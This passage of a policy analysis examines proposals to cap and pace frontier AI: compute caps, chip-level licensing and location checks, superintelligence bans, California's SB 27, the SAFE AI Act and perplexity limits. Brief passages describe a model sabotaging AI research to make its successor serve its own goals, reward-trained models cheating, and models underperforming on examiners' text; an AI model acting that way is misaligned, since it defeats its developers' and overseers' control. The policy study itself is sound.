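|---|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | 10²⁵ FLOP (registration) | 10²² FLOP (approval and monitoring) | 10²⁵ FLOP (licence) |
| Training prohibited | Above 10²⁷ FLOP | Above 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for post-training | No compute limit; bans on certain capabilities |
| Speed limit on running a model | 10²⁰ FLOP per second | None | None |
| Smallest cluster covered | About 1,000 H100s ($31 million) | More than 16 H100s ($500,000) | About 100 H100s ($3 million) |

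### Checking what the chips are doing

Aguirre would build much of the enforcement into the hardware. Each chip would hold a secret cryptographic key for signing messages, much as phones already use such keys to refuse unapproved software. A "governor", by default the company that sold the chip, would send the chip a signed licence for a fixed amount of computation. Once that was used up, the chip would need another licence. A cluster running at 10²⁰ FLOP per second with a daily licence would need 116 licences to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so the governor would have many chances to refuse. A chip could also require signatures from several governors, which would let the United States and China each block a run.

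The governor could check a chip's location by timing its replies, because no signal travels faster than light. If a signed reply arrives within two milliseconds of the request, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. Restricting each chip's connections to an allow-list of other chips would stop an owner from joining small clusters into a large one.

Aguirre thinks that existing chips have the hardware for a first version of this. Scher and colleagues are more doubtful, because remote methods are at an early stage and an owner could decline to install the new firmware. They want inspectors to have continuing physical access, and intelligence agencies to find existing chips through sales records, power consumption and whistleblowers. Aguirre's approach may be enough for a listed American company that fears prosecution. But a government that wanted to cheat would have the chips and skilled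 engineers to tamper with them, so Scher and colleagues' more cautious approach suits that case better.

Some error would remain even if companies cooperated. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a plan for auditing how companies divide their compute. They estimate that strong measures could hold the error to about 6 percent when a company is trying to cheat. Six percent of 10²⁷ FLOP is three times the compute used to train GPT-4. An error that size would matter a great deal if developers were working right up to the cap, but very little if the cap had a wide margin of safety.

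### Banning superintelligence outright

A ban on superintelligence goes further than a compute cap because it applies regardless of how much compute the system uses. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Tens of thousands of people signed it. The prohibition would remain until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supported it.

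These conditions are stricter than a safety case in one way, because the public could refuse a system that every expert considered safe. They are also vaguer, since the statement does not say who would decide whether there was a consensus. Scher and colleagues suggest more concrete tests for lifting their proposed treaty, such as several years in which alignment researchers reliably solve the problems they set out to solve, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under global monitoring. They think this may take decades.

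The bill that Sanders and Casar introduced on 23 September 2026 would make the prohibition permanent. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), it defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The sponsors' earlier summary covered systems that matched humans across a broad range of tasks, so the new wording is less likely to cover models already on sale. Companies that broke the ban would face what the Office of Sen. Sanders calls the "corporate death penalty".

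Like Aguirre's upper tiers, a ban on a capability has a timing problem, because a developer discovers what a model can do only after training it. The bill deals with this partly by basing its temporary pause on compute. The pause covers systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more, a threshold that about 30 models had passed by 2025. After the pause, a company would need a charter from the new Department of Artificial Intelligence to build or sell such systems.

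The bill also lists warning signs of superintelligence, which may be its broadest provision. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that it would ban systems with "precursor characteristics", including the capacity to deceive humans, to modify their own functions or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Stan, however, describes self-modification only as a sign to watch for. If the characteristics do trigger a ban, the capacity to deceive could cover most current chatbots, because they can write a convincing lie on request.

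Sanders has also proposed limiting the total amount of compute. His *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. Owners could still use all their existing data centres for one very large model.

### How better algorithms wear down a cap

Better algorithms weaken a fixed cap just as they weaken a fixed trigger threshold. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, a cap that starts at C₀ has to fall after t years to

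C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

to hold capability constant. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that g is about 3. The nine-month doubling time in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* works out to 2.5. Both estimates describe years in which people did nearly all the research, and AI systems could speed it up, so the table includes a hypothetical rate of 10.

| Years since the cap began | g = 2.5 | g = 3 | g = 10 |
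|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ |
| 1 | 4.0 × 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ |
| 5 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 10²² |

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, a cap would have to fall by almost 9 percent a month to keep allowing the same capability. If governments had adopted a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP when Aguirre proposed it, the cap would now have to be about 1.5 × 10²⁶. It would reach MIRI's 10²⁴ a little over six years after adoption.

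Progress also comes in jumps. According to the same 2024 research, the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. After another invention of that size, a regulator would have to learn of it and then immediately lower a cap of 10²⁷ to 1.4 × 10²⁶.

MIRI's draft lets the head of the technical body change a threshold in an emergency, but the change lasts only 30 days unless the Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China, approves it. Either country could therefore block a permanent cut. In a deadlock, the old threshold would stay in force and allow more capability every month.

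The limit on hardware weakens in the same way. If the computing power needed for a given task fell by a factor of 3 each year, a single H100 could do the work of 16 in about two and a half years. Hardware also gets cheaper, by about 30 percent a year for the same performance, according to a study that Aguirre cites. If both trends continued, the cost of reaching a given capability would fall by a factor of about 4.3 a year. A training run that costs $100 million today would then cost about $70,000 in five years, and no government could monitor everybody who can spend that much on computers.

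For this reason, Scher and colleagues would also restrict research. Their treaty would control or prohibit work on more efficient training methods for general-purpose AI, on faster AI chips and on training spread across distant computers. Narrow applications such as medical diagnosis would remain unrestricted. They cite a US rule that treats certain nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the prohibited research. They admit that such a ban would normally be a bad idea.

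A limit on research would also be much harder to enforce than a compute cap, because a researcher can have an idea without a data centre. The small number of experts makes enforcement easier, but this will help less as AI systems learn to do the research. Those systems also need chips, though, and inspectors could look for them. Without some limit on research, a compute cap provides a few extra years at most. Aguirre accepts that his caps will become harder to maintain and perhaps irrelevant, but he values the time they would give.

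### Whether compute measures danger

Compute is a poor measure of a single model's risk. A small model that specialises in viruses could be more dangerous than a huge one that translates novels, but a cap would stop only the huge one. Supporters can reply that a cap is meant to limit how far developers go into a range where nobody can predict what a model will do, not to rank models by danger. On this view, other rules have to deal with known dangers from models below the cap.

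OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limiting models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, instead of by computing power, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Better algorithms would not weaken this limit as they weaken a compute cap, because perplexity measures the finished model, regardless of how much computing power was used to train it. But a developer knows the exact perplexity only once training is under way, so a regulator could no longer tell in advance, by counting chips, whether a model would exceed the limit.

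A related objection is that a fixed compute threshold eventually covers small companies. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, raised this objection on 17 October 2026 to Anthropic's draft bill, which classes models above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier models. He said the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November he added that large laboratories could absorb compliance costs more easily than smaller rivals, EconoTimes reported.

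The cost of reaching a fixed compute threshold falls as chip rental prices fall. An H100 chip running at 40 percent of full speed needs about 7 million hours to perform 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that costs $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can already afford. At the same price, 10²⁴ FLOP costs $1.4 million and 10²⁷ FLOP costs $1.4 billion. If prices fall by 30 percent a year, 10²⁵ FLOP will cost less than $5 million in three years.

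Adding a test of revenue or research spending, as several current laws and bills do, can answer the objection for disclosure duties but not for a cap. To keep exempting small companies, the threshold would have to rise as compute gets cheaper, but to hold capability constant it would have to fall as algorithms improve. Sacks's preference makes sense if the danger comes only from the most advanced models at any given time. If a certain level of capability is dangerous in itself, a start-up that reaches it cheaply is as much of a problem as a large company, and the threshold has to fall even though it will catch more companies.

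### If China does not stop

The most common political objection to a cap is that a rival would keep developing AI. According to Roll Call, Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was well ahead of China. Scher and colleagues agree that one country stopping by itself would achieve little. They estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause.

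A simple model shows when two countries could keep an agreement. Suppose that building superintelligence leads to disaster with probability q, whoever builds it, and that a disaster costs each country D. If all goes well, the winner of the race gains W and the loser loses L. If both countries stop, neither gains or loses anything. A country that breaks the agreement while the other keeps it can expect

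(1 − q)W − qD

This is negative, so that cheating does not pay, if

W / D < q / (1 − q)

If the chance of disaster is 10 percent, a country does better to keep the agreement unless the benefit of winning is more than a ninth of the harm from a disaster. If the disaster is extinction, very few benefits are that large. At a 0.1 percent chance, cheating is the better choice once the benefit exceeds about a thousandth of the harm.

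But if the other country is already racing, racing is always the better choice in this model. The disaster may happen anyway, and a country that joins the race has an even chance of gaining W instead of losing L. Racing would be less attractive if competition made both sides careless and raised q. Two governments that take the danger seriously would both want to stop, but only if each could be sure that the other had. Verification is therefore enough for them, while governments that think the danger is tiny would also need the threat of punishment.

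MIRI's proposed treaty would penalise a state that tries to build superintelligence, starting with sanctions and, as a last resort, using targeted cyber or military attacks on the facilities. A member could leave after giving 12 months' notice, and the others could use that time to make sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence. The threat of force is the most dangerous part of the plan, because an attack on a nuclear power's data centres could start a war, and the attacker might have misread the evidence.

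Aguirre's proposal and Sanders and Casar's bill would both pause American development without waiting for other countries. Under Aguirre's proposal, the government could lift the pause if others did not follow. Under the bill, the new department would work with the State Department on international agreements during the pause. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory pause without an international agreement. If the department took two years to write its rules and the American lead was six months, China could be well ahead by the time the pause ended. The United States could slow China's progress by tightening controls on chip exports, which the bill's sponsors also propose.

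### The surveillance of hardware

Aguirre replies to worries about privacy that only owners of large clusters would come under his system, that the governor would monitor how much they computed but not their data or models, and that anyone could inspect the monitoring software. A cluster of 1,000 H100s costs about $31 million, so hardly any private individual owns one. He concedes that faster chips would bring smaller clusters under the rules, possibly down to single processors, and that at the national level the system resembles nationalising computing power.

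MIRI's plan is much more intrusive from the start. Inspectors would visit facilities the size of a university laboratory's cluster, officials would interview researchers about their work, and intelligence services would search for hidden chips. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course carries a greater risk of tyranny, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence could leave perhaps one to ten people in charge of the most powerful technology ever made.

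That comparison depends on superintelligence being close and controllable enough to serve its owners. If it is far off, the public would live under the surveillance for decades before anyone could build it. The danger of abuse also grows with the number of machines monitored, and better algorithms would keep increasing that number. An early cap covering a few hundred large data centres would be easier to reconcile with privacy than a late one that had to cover ordinary offices and homes.

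## Limits on the pace of development

A pacing limit is a legal limit on how fast AI capability grows, or on the resources used to increase it. A compute cap of 10²⁷ FLOP forbids a larger model whether it is built this year or in ten years, but a pacing limit could allow that model if the developer took long enough to reach it. The extra time would let evaluators, safety researchers and legislators deal with one level of capability before the next arrives.

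Supporters worry most about AI systems that do the research that improves AI, because progress could then speed itself up. Suppose developers need 12 months to produce a new generation of models, and each generation halves the time needed for the one after it. The first four generations take

12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 = 22.5 months

and the fifth takes about three weeks. If evaluators need two months to test a generation, they will still be testing the third when the fourth arrives. A rule that generations must be at least six months apart would not affect the first two, but would delay the fourth until month 30. Real progress might speed up much less, since it also depends on chips and on experiments that nobody can hurry. A fixed compute cap would not prevent this acceleration, because better algorithms can improve models without larger training runs.

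In late July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, take this to mean controlling when developers in a given country, or worldwide, produce AI above a specified level of capability. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, uses the same phrase in his essays *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The second essay discusses steps Anthropic is taking voluntarily and refers to a "waiting period" before a company uses a new model for its own AI research. A California bill would make such a period compulsory.

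### What SB 27 would require

State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026, the same day as AB 1. SB 27's sponsors are California Attorney General Rob Bonta and the advocacy groups Encode and the Secure AI Project. The AI Futures Project supports the bill and advised the Secure AI Project on it. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) is the AI Futures Project's detailed assessment.

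The bill's main limits apply to a "very large frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months, counting compute and staff pay. Becker said the bill would cover the five fastest-moving laboratories but did not name them, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

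The first limit is a cap on the share of its compute that a company may use for frontier research and development, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents that do research.

The second limit is the waiting period, which applies to models above 10²⁵ FLOP and runs from the developer's last change to a model's weights. Until it ends, the company may train and evaluate the model, serve it to customers and use it for safety and security. It may not use the model to automate frontier research, or use the model's output to make material improvements to its AI designs or training methods. A company could sell a new coding model the day it was finished, but would have to wait before using it to improve the training code for its successor. Because any change to the weights restarts the period, a company that updates its models often would probably freeze a copy for research.

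From July 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services could also limit the rate of AI progress in other ways, or require that a minimum share of compute go to safety. Mowshowitz thinks the bill might allow absolute limits on capability. Focal News reports that the office would review and adjust the cap and the waiting period every quarter. It would first have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

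Developers would publish monthly "frontier visibility reports" on what their models can do and how they divide their compute among risk mitigation, research and customers. The reports would also include surveys of employees, with questions about how much AI speeds up their work. This information could reveal an acceleration in research before a developer releases a more capable model.

| Provision | Start | What the bill leaves open |
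|---|---|---|
| Cap on research compute | 1 April 2027 | The percentage |
| Waiting period | 1 April 2027 | Its length |
| Further limits set by the state | July 2027 | What the limits would be |
| Independent verification of the monthly reports | 1 October 2028 | The cost, which Becker said was still being worked out |
| Fines, per violation per day | When a company breaks the law | The percentage of worldwide revenue |

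The first date, April 2027, is ambitious. Like AB 1, SB 27 would need a two-thirds vote to take effect before the following January, and the legislature would have less than three months to pass it once the session begins in earnest.

Only the attorney general could enforce the law, through court orders and civil fines. The maximum daily fine is $1 million or an unspecified percentage of annual revenue, whichever is greater. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue that broke one rule for a year at $1 million a day would pay $365 million, or 0.7 percent of its revenue, which it might accept as a cost of staying ahead. If the legislature set the percentage at 0.1 percent, the maximum would be $50 million a day, and the company would owe more than a third of its annual revenue.

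Other state senators want to pause self-improving AI rather than slow it. On the same day, they introduced a package that includes a temporary moratorium, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

### How much a research cap slows development

Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and uses 60 for research, and the law limits research to 40 percent. It must immediately cut research compute by a third, to 40 units. If its total compute doubles every year, its research compute returns to 60 units after t years, where

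40 × 2ᵗ = 60, so t = log₂(60/40) ≈ 0.58 years

Without the cap, the company would have had 90 units for research after about seven months. The cap delays the whole schedule by seven months, but research compute still doubles every year. To stop it from growing, the state would have to halve the permitted share every year.

| Years since the cap began | Total compute | Research without a cap | Research at 40% | Share that would hold research at 40 units |
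|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| 1 | 200 | 120 | 80 | 20% |
| 2 | 400 | 240 | 160 | 10% |
| 3 | 800 | 480 | 320 | 5% |

The office could make such reductions at quarterly reviews. To hold research at 40 units, it would have to lower the share by about 16 percent each quarter, from 40 percent to 33.6, then 28.3. The final column also shows how severe the rule would become, since after three years the company would have to find other uses for 95 percent of its computers.

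A cap on research's share of compute also rewards expansion. The company could lawfully return to 60 units of research by increasing its total compute from 100 to 150 units and using the other 90 to serve customers. If it had too few paying customers, it could cut its prices. A cap on the absolute amount of research compute would avoid this incentive but would not adjust for differences in company size.

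The August proposals from the AI Futures Project instead set minimum shares of compute for particular uses. For example, Lifland and colleagues suggest requiring companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for everything else. By the same formula, a company that now uses 60 percent of its compute for research would need about three and a half years to get back to the amount it uses now.

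They also propose a way to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable. The two overlap, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. The company would publish nearly all the code and results from its safety compute. Its rivals could then copy any advance it tried to hide there, so auditors would not have to judge each project's purpose. SB 27 separates risk mitigation from research in its reports, so its evaluators will need some way to make the same distinction.

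### What the waiting period adds

The compute cap would have its strongest effect immediately, while the waiting period would matter more after AI had taken over the research. If people still do most of the work, using an older AI assistant slows them only a little. But if a company could build a new model in two months with the help of its latest one, it could complete six rounds of improvement in a year without a waiting period. With a nine-month wait, which is the August proposals' best guess at the right length, each round would take 11 months.

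A fixed wait also becomes more restrictive as progress speeds up. If AI improves five times as fast as usual, a model that is nine months old is behind by almost four years of progress at the usual rate.

Lifland and colleagues give a second reason for the delay. A model capable enough to sabotage AI research might try to make its successor serve its own goals instead of the developer's. The waiting period delays such a model's access to that research, and in the meantime customers and evaluators may find faults that the company missed.

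### Ways around the limits

Lifland and colleagues think the most serious weakness in SB 27 is that its limits cover only models above 10²⁵ FLOP. A company could do its research with smaller models, which have no waiting period and might escape the compute cap too. They think algorithms are probably improving fast enough for a new model below the threshold to outperform a larger one that is several months old by the time the company may use it.

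Past rates of progress alone don't support that claim. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, after nine months 10²⁵ FLOP can achieve what used to take about 2.3 × 10²⁵. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP to match a nine-month-old model trained with 10²⁶, algorithms would have to become ten times as efficient in that time. DeepSeek-R1 outperformed the original GPT-4 with about a fifth of the training compute, but it came out nearly two years later. The loophole is serious if AI has already made research much faster, as the AI Futures Project believes, or if a company trains the small model on a large one's output. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption, and there is little reason to keep it, because the companies covered by the bill are all large enough to comply.

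The threshold also affects which companies the bill covers, since only research spending on models above 10²⁵ FLOP counts toward the $1 billion. A company that moved enough of its spending to smaller models could fall outside the bill.

Another weakness is the accounting. The bill counts operations but lets each developer choose how to measure them. Suppose half of a company's chips are rated at twice as many operations a second as the other half, although all of them do the same amount of useful work. If the company puts research on the lower-rated half, research uses 50 percent of its real capacity. The reported share is

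1 ÷ (1 + 2) ≈ 33 percent

and the company passes a 40 percent cap. A developer with many kinds of chip has more opportunities to do this than one with a single kind, so the method is unfair as well as imprecise. A common table of ratings for each chip would remove much of the freedom to choose.

SB 27's cap would begin in April 2027, but independent verification would not start until October 2028. During those 18 months, nobody outside the company would have to check its figures, and the regulator would have no power to audit them. The bill would depend mostly on whistleblowers and on companies' fear of being caught later. Dean and Larsen estimate that auditors could hold the error to about 6 percent, assuming strong measures against cheating.

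Research could also move to other companies. A start-up could use a frontier developer's newest model for AI research without any waiting period, and the developer would count the compute as customer service. If the developer then bought the start-up or licensed its methods, the company the law was supposed to slow would get the results. The waiting period could also be hard to enforce because its definition is somewhat vague. For example, a court might have to decide whether an engineer who asks a new model to explain a bug is using it to automate research.

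Even without these loopholes, Lifland and colleagues fear that the bill may be too weak and come too late. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thinks there is an even chance that an AI better than the best human AI researchers will exist by May 2027, a month after the limits would begin. His co-authors' median estimates are later in 2027. They think the bill might, "quite optimistically", gain about a year for safety research and negotiating a more durable slowdown.

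### Why supporters want a law

A company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to its rivals. White reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke at the bill's launch, said companies were neglecting basic safety practices for fear of falling behind. Becker also blamed the race between companies for progress outpacing safety checks. A rule that binds all five leading laboratories would remove most of the disadvantage of slowing down, at least within the United States. Foreign rivals remain a problem, though Lifland and colleagues argued in August that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced algorithms to steal.

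Some employees of the affected companies support the bill in a personal capacity. Mowshowitz lists Jason Wolfe and Leo Gao of OpenAI, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who hopes that Google will endorse it. Wolfe based his support on what he had heard about the bills. The pseudonymous commentator Roon worries about limiting research to a fraction of compute but likes other parts of SB 27.

Mowshowitz endorses the bill but says he would not have endorsed a similar one a year ago, because he feared officials would implement it badly or too aggressively. He changed his mind because he now thinks that in less than a year AI could begin to improve itself without human help. His earlier fear is still the best argument against the bill. The legislature would give an emergency services office quarterly control over the research of some of the world's most valuable companies, and a mistake could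 delay useful products or safety work that needs large experiments. People who expect self-improvement to be decades away, or to proceed slowly, have little reason to accept that risk now. They could reasonably prefer to start with the monthly reports and add limits if the reports show research speeding up.

That compromise depends on the state acting quickly once it sees the signs. In the example of halving times, about five months pass between the second generation and the fifth, which is less time than a legislature usually takes to pass a law. Giving the office standby powers, with the limits and the evidence needed to trigger them written in advance, would be faster.

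### Bounds on growth in the SAFE AI Act

The leading federal proposal for pacing AI development is the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs (Democrat), Celeste Maloy (Republican) and Don Beyer (Democrat). They published an outline on 19 November 2026 and a discussion draft about two weeks later.

The draft bill from Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release, according to Hashim and colleagues. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts rely instead on independent verification organisations. Under the draft, models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions against third parties.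 In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors also promise civil penalties and call the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law.

The draft would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, make companies state limits on how fast their models improve, or on what goes into developing them, and then keep to those limits. CAISI could also require set levels of "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Unlike SB 27, the draft would impose no pacing limit until CAISI required one, and the wording suggests that companies might write the first version of their own limits.

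A bound on capability growth would need a scale. Epoch AI's index is one candidate. On Anthropic's version of it, the step from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview was 16 points in about four and a half months. If CAISI had allowed growth of 20 points a year, that step would have had to take

16 ÷ 20 = 0.8 years, or about 9.6 months

A developer that accidentally trained a model above the line would have to keep it switched off for the remaining five months, while protecting it from theft. A bound on inputs such as research compute would avoid that problem, because developers can measure their inputs as they use them. But it would miss a sudden improvement in algorithms, which the index would capture.

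Hashim considers the timetable the draft's biggest weakness. The Secretary of Commerce could order an emergency halt almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, the pacing power would begin around September 2028. According to the AI Futures Project's forecasts, automated research would already be under way by then.

### Perplexity as a speed limit

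Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed on 30 November 2026 that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before going past each limit, and the limits would change over time (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). They suggested perplexity, Jakub Pachocki's alternative to a compute cap, as the measure. They also said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

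To calculate perplexity, an evaluator has the model read a passage one token at a time and give a probability to every possible next token. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over N tokens

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

Suppose the passage has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had four equally likely options. Perfect prediction gives a perplexity of 1. Because lower scores are better, the legal limit would be a minimum. Companies might first agree not to go below 6 on a chosen set of texts, then lower the minimum to 5.5 once they had shown that their safeguards were good enough.

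The logarithm of perplexity is the loss that scaling laws describe, so it falls smoothly as training compute grows. A developer can therefore roughly forecast it before a training run and stop the run at the limit. This makes perplexity more practical for limiting the pace of development than a test of dangerous abilities, because those abilities can appear suddenly.

Perplexity scores are comparable only if everyone uses the same text and accounts for differences in how models divide it into tokens. Suppose model A has a perplexity of 8 on tokens that average four characters, and model B has a perplexity of 10 on tokens that average five. Converted to bits per character, the scores are

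A: log₂ 8 ÷ 4 = 0.75, and B: log₂ 10 ÷ 5 ≈ 0.66

Model B predicts the text better despite its higher perplexity. Regulators could solve this problem by setting the limit in bits per character.

Perplexity is harder to connect to ability relative to humans, which is what Altman and Brockman want to limit. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even quite small language models predicted the next token better than people did, though those models were far worse than people at most useful work. Somebody would have to decide, from other evidence, which perplexity corresponds to a dangerous lead over humans.

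Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic who helped to establish the scaling laws for loss in 2020, replied on 4 December in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, and that using it as a measure would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

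Reasoning models show why the first objection matters. OpenAI's o1 gained much of its ability from working through problems at length, and a model can improve at that without getting better at predicting ordinary text. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore differ greatly in what they can do as agents.

Developers could easily game this limit because, unlike on an ordinary benchmark, they would benefit from a worse score. Suppose a model gives the correct next token a probability of 90 percent, and its developer adjusts the output to show 50 percent. The correct token is still the model's first choice, so its answers need not change, but its perplexity on such tokens rises from 1.11 to 2. An examiner with access to the model could undo this adjustment by rescaling the probabilities, but would find it harder to detect a model trained to do badly only on the kind of text the examiner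 uses.

The third objection is that if the law restricted only perplexity, companies could stop pre-training at the limit and put the rest of their compute into reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. That could make the models more dangerous, because a model rewarded for results may learn to get the reward by cheating. A regulator could add a separate cap on compute for reinforcement learning, but would then have to check how each company classifies its computing, as California would under SB 27.

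Altman and Brockman's limits would also depend on companies keeping their agreement. Newsweek reports that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called industry standards a good first step but not enough. He wrote that governments would need to define "the safe frontier for AI development in law" in 2027.

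## Do hard limits follow from registration and audit?

Supporters of hard limits often present them as the next step after registration and audit. Some mean that anyone who accepts the milder rules must logically accept the stricter ones. Others mean that the milder rules supply the records and inspectors that stricter rules need, or that legislatures that pass milder rules tend to pass stricter ones later. A legislator could believe one of these claims and doubt the others, so each needs its own evidence.

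### The argument in five steps

The logical claim rests on a chain of five statements:

1. Governments require registration and audit because frontier AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. An audit needs a standard that a developer can fail.
3. Penalties after the event cannot deter or repair a harm that is irreversible or larger than the company.
4. A developer should therefore need permission, and get it only by proving that its model is safe enough.
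5. Where nobody can supply the proof, the law should limit the activity.

The statement about catastrophe describes the existing laws well, but a legislator can vote for reporting to find out how serious the danger is, without committing to hard limits. Bommasani and colleagues, whose 2025 report shaped SB 53, noted that experts disagree about the probability of severe harm. They recommended policies that would generate evidence and took no side on any particular bill.

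Supporting registration and audit does commit people to being willing to act on some findings, since reports that would always be ignored are useless. A legislator who demands reports on catastrophic risk should be able to name a finding that would justify stopping a developer. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set conditions for moving from reporting to licensing. Its 24 authors, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, thought governments could start on safety standards and reporting at once. They thought licensing should wait until there was evidence of a sufficient chance of large-scale harm and other methods looked inadequate, because they feared that licensing the systems of 2023 would burden developers out of proportion to the risk.

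An audit needs a standard, but the standard need not be a risk bound. A financial auditor checks whether a company's accounts are accurate, and a failing company can pass if it discloses its troubles. AI audits could work the same way. In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Governor Newsom asked his agencies to consider outside verification of the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers already file. If the auditor checked only for accuracy, a developer that truthfully described a dangerous model would pass. Other standards cover a single precaution, such as keeping test machines off the internet, and an inspector can check those without estimating the total risk.

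### Where liability runs out

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by the Harvard Law School economist Steven Shavell, explains when the threat of lawsuits makes companies careful enough. Lawsuits have two advantages: companies usually know more about their own risks than officials do, and courts spend money only on cases where something has gone wrong. Lawsuits work badly when victims are unlikely to sue successfully because the damage is hard to trace, or when a company can cause more harm than it can pay for, as with Aguirre's liability scheme. Both problems would arise if a chatbot's advice led to a pandemic.

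Let A be the most a company can pay, H the harm from a disaster, and p₀ and p₁ the yearly chances of that disaster without and with a safety measure that costs c a year. The measure is worth its cost to society if

c < (p₀ − p₁) × H

but a company that cares only about lawsuits will pay for it only if

c < (p₀ − p₁) × min(A, H)

Suppose a company worth $500 billion could cause a $5 trillion disaster, and a safety measure costing $5 billion a year would cut the yearly chance from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The measure would reduce society's expected losses by $25 billion a year, five times its cost. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected losses would fall by only $2.5 billion a year, and it would not adopt the measure. If the disaster were human extinction, no court would remain to hold the company liable.

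The best reply is to make companies pay for near misses, as the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a small accident shows that a company took a risk of a disaster it could never pay for, the court would add punitive damages for that risk. If about 100 small accidents of some kind happen for every $5 trillion disaster, each would cost the company an extra $50 billion. Ten of them would bankrupt the company in the example, probably well before the disaster.

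Weil's scheme would considerably narrow the gap, but only for dangers that are preceded by warning signs. A court would also have to estimate how many small accidents to expect for each disaster, which is as hard as measuring the risk directly. American nuclear law relies on licensing, rather than damages of this kind, to prevent accidents. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what reactor owners can owe after an accident.

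The prospect of dying in a catastrophe may not be enough to make executives stop, which is a reply to another objection, that they already have every reason to avoid one. An executive who expects a rival to build the same system anyway may think stopping would do little for their own safety, and several have continued while publicly putting the chance of disaster at 10 percent or higher.

### From preventing harm to requiring permission

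The three premises make a good case for preventing harm before it happens, but requiring permission is only one way to do that. A government could also order specific precautions, send inspectors and halt a model when the inspectors find something wrong. The case for requiring permission therefore also depends on the claim that inspectors would often be too late.

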